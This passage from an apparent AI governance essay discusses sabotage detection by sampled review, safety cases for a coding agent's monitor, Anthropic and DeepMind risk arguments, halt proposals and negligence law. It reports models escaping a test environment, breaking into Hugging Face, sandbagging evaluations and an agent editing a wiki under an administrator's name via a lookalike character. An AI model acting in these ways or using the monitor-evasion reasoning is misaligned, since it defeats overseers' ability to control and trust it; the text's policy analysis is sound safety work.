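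The share of outputs that people examine is still only a partial guide to whether they would catch sabotage. If ten of the 10,000 changes in a month contain deliberate sabotage and reviewers read a random 5 per cent, they have about a 40 per cent chance of reading at least one of the ten. If they recognise sabotage only half the time, their chance of catching any falls to 22 per cent. A regulator could see from quarterly figures that people had come to review only a small share of outputs, but the company would still need other protections, such as automated monitoring and limits on what each agent can change.

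### Managers who know the risk and go ahead

Executives with good information may still make incautious decisions. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. According to her sources, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

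The sources are unnamed, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Two dozen sources cannot show what most staff think. But some of them had direct knowledge of what releasing these models would mean, and their account fits the earlier report that OpenAI's executives put release dates ahead of a warning about monitoring.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It also paused some training, but only after its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic told Axios that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These are real sacrifices, but both companies still decide for themselves when a delay is worth it.

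Naming an accountable manager barely changes this calculation if the penalty is small. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly affect a decision about a $500 million launch, and the company would pay it, not the manager. A manager who delays may also lose customers to a rival that does not. This is a good reason to give someone outside the company the power to stop every developer on the same terms. Altman has publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Such limits would still need managers to carry them out and examiners to check compliance.

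### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators have long written them. The author begins with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would support it, and attaches evidence to each. For the invented developer's coding agent, the overall claim might be that the agent cannot cause serious harm by secretly working against the company:

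| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the internet | Security staff try to connect from its account every day and fail |
| The monitor runs on every copy of the agent | An auditor compares the list of running copies with the monitor's records |
| The monitor catches sabotage | Engineers plant 200 harmful code changes and it flags 188 |
| Someone stops the agent after a serious alert | Staff respond in time in unannounced drills |

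A governance file would usually cover only who runs the monitor and who responds to alerts. A reader would also need the technical results to know whether the monitor could catch anything, but those results alone would not show whether anyone had switched it on. The safety case connects the two and shows which claims its conclusion depends on. A reviewer can also challenge it with a counter-case, for example that the agent could hide sabotage in a form the engineers never planted.

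In 2025, Google DeepMind published such an argument for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company reasoned that a model could cause severe harm through secret scheming only if it was good at both evading oversight and understanding its own situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both, so Google DeepMind concluded that it lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. This kind of argument no longer holds once a model passes the tests, and it fails if a model deliberately does badly on them. It would be very hard to make for models like those that escaped OpenAI's test environment. The developer of such a model would have to rely on safeguards or show that the model does not want to cause harm, and nobody yet knows how to show that convincingly.

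Anthropic's risk reports are a looser version of the same idea. A pilot report in October 2025 examined whether its Claude Opus 4 model might undermine people's control, for instance by sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. An internal team of critics and METR both reviewed the report and agreed with the level of risk, but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. In 2026, METR reviewed the sections on AI that automates research. It objected to the evidence in May and agreed in November that the risk was low.

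The reviewers have therefore mostly accepted Anthropic's overall judgement while finding weaknesses in the reasoning behind it. This may be because the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous, so the conclusion did not depend on every step of the argument. As models improve, the conclusion will depend on more of those steps. The EU code already requires developers to submit a detailed argument that a model's risks are acceptable, so regulators could ask for stronger arguments without a new law.

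A safety case can also become a formality. If the chief executive has already announced a launch date, the people who write the case will be under pressure to conclude that the system is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse would require an adequate case at each checkpoint before work continues, and would separate the people who estimate the risks from those who manage them. Her proposed board could refuse permission to continue if the case was weak.

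### From a halt in training to ordinary accountability

At one end of the debate, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. They think nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals, and that humanity would not get a second try. If they are right, a well-run safety committee could do harm by making continued training look responsible, much as Green argues that human oversight can make a bad algorithm seem acceptable.

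A halt would also need governance, because someone has to order it and others have to check that developers are not secretly training a new model on their chips. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes research on ways to verify an international agreement, possibly with mechanisms built into the chips. She would continue development for now but keep the option of abandoning the race if evidence showed that nobody could win it safely.

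Others think that regulation could keep people in control while AI research continues. Piper wants governments to regulate the developers, and ARI's blueprint describes in detail one way to do this. Ginns and colleagues argue that it may be possible to oversee even AI that improves itself. These proposals depend on governments hiring enough experts and acting before AI research moves too fast for quarterly reports and periodic reviews.

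Experts also disagree about how unusual the problem is. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes some observers who expected automated research to make AI harder to understand and control, and others who saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The workshop took place before the sharp rise in automation at Anthropic and OpenAI, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

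*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for the second view. It argues that people can control AI with familiar methods such as limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes, and that companies often have commercial reasons to use them. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, says that talk of rogue agents unhelpfully treats them as human, although he also reports that worried researchers want a slowdown. The incidents of 2026 partly support this view, since missing monitors and a wrongly configured network are ordinary engineering failures. But the agents also did things that ordinary software does not, such as editing a wiki under an administrator's name with one letter replaced by its Cyrillic lookalike.

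If familiar methods are enough, existing law may already give managers a reason to use them. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards carry legal force in America because courts can consult them when deciding whether a company was negligent. Following common practice is not always a defence. In 1932, a court found a tugboat unfit because it had no working radio receiver. Most tugs did without one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A developer could similarly be negligent for testing dangerous models without monitors, even if its rivals did the same.

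Even so, Kierans and colleagues do not think existing law is enough. They want developers to document their risk decisions more fully and suggest that a federal body certify their practices. They also point out that America's law on nuclear accidents caps operators' liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry. Victims receive money quickly, but the damage can be far larger than the cap. An AI developer's funds could also fall short of the damage it causes.
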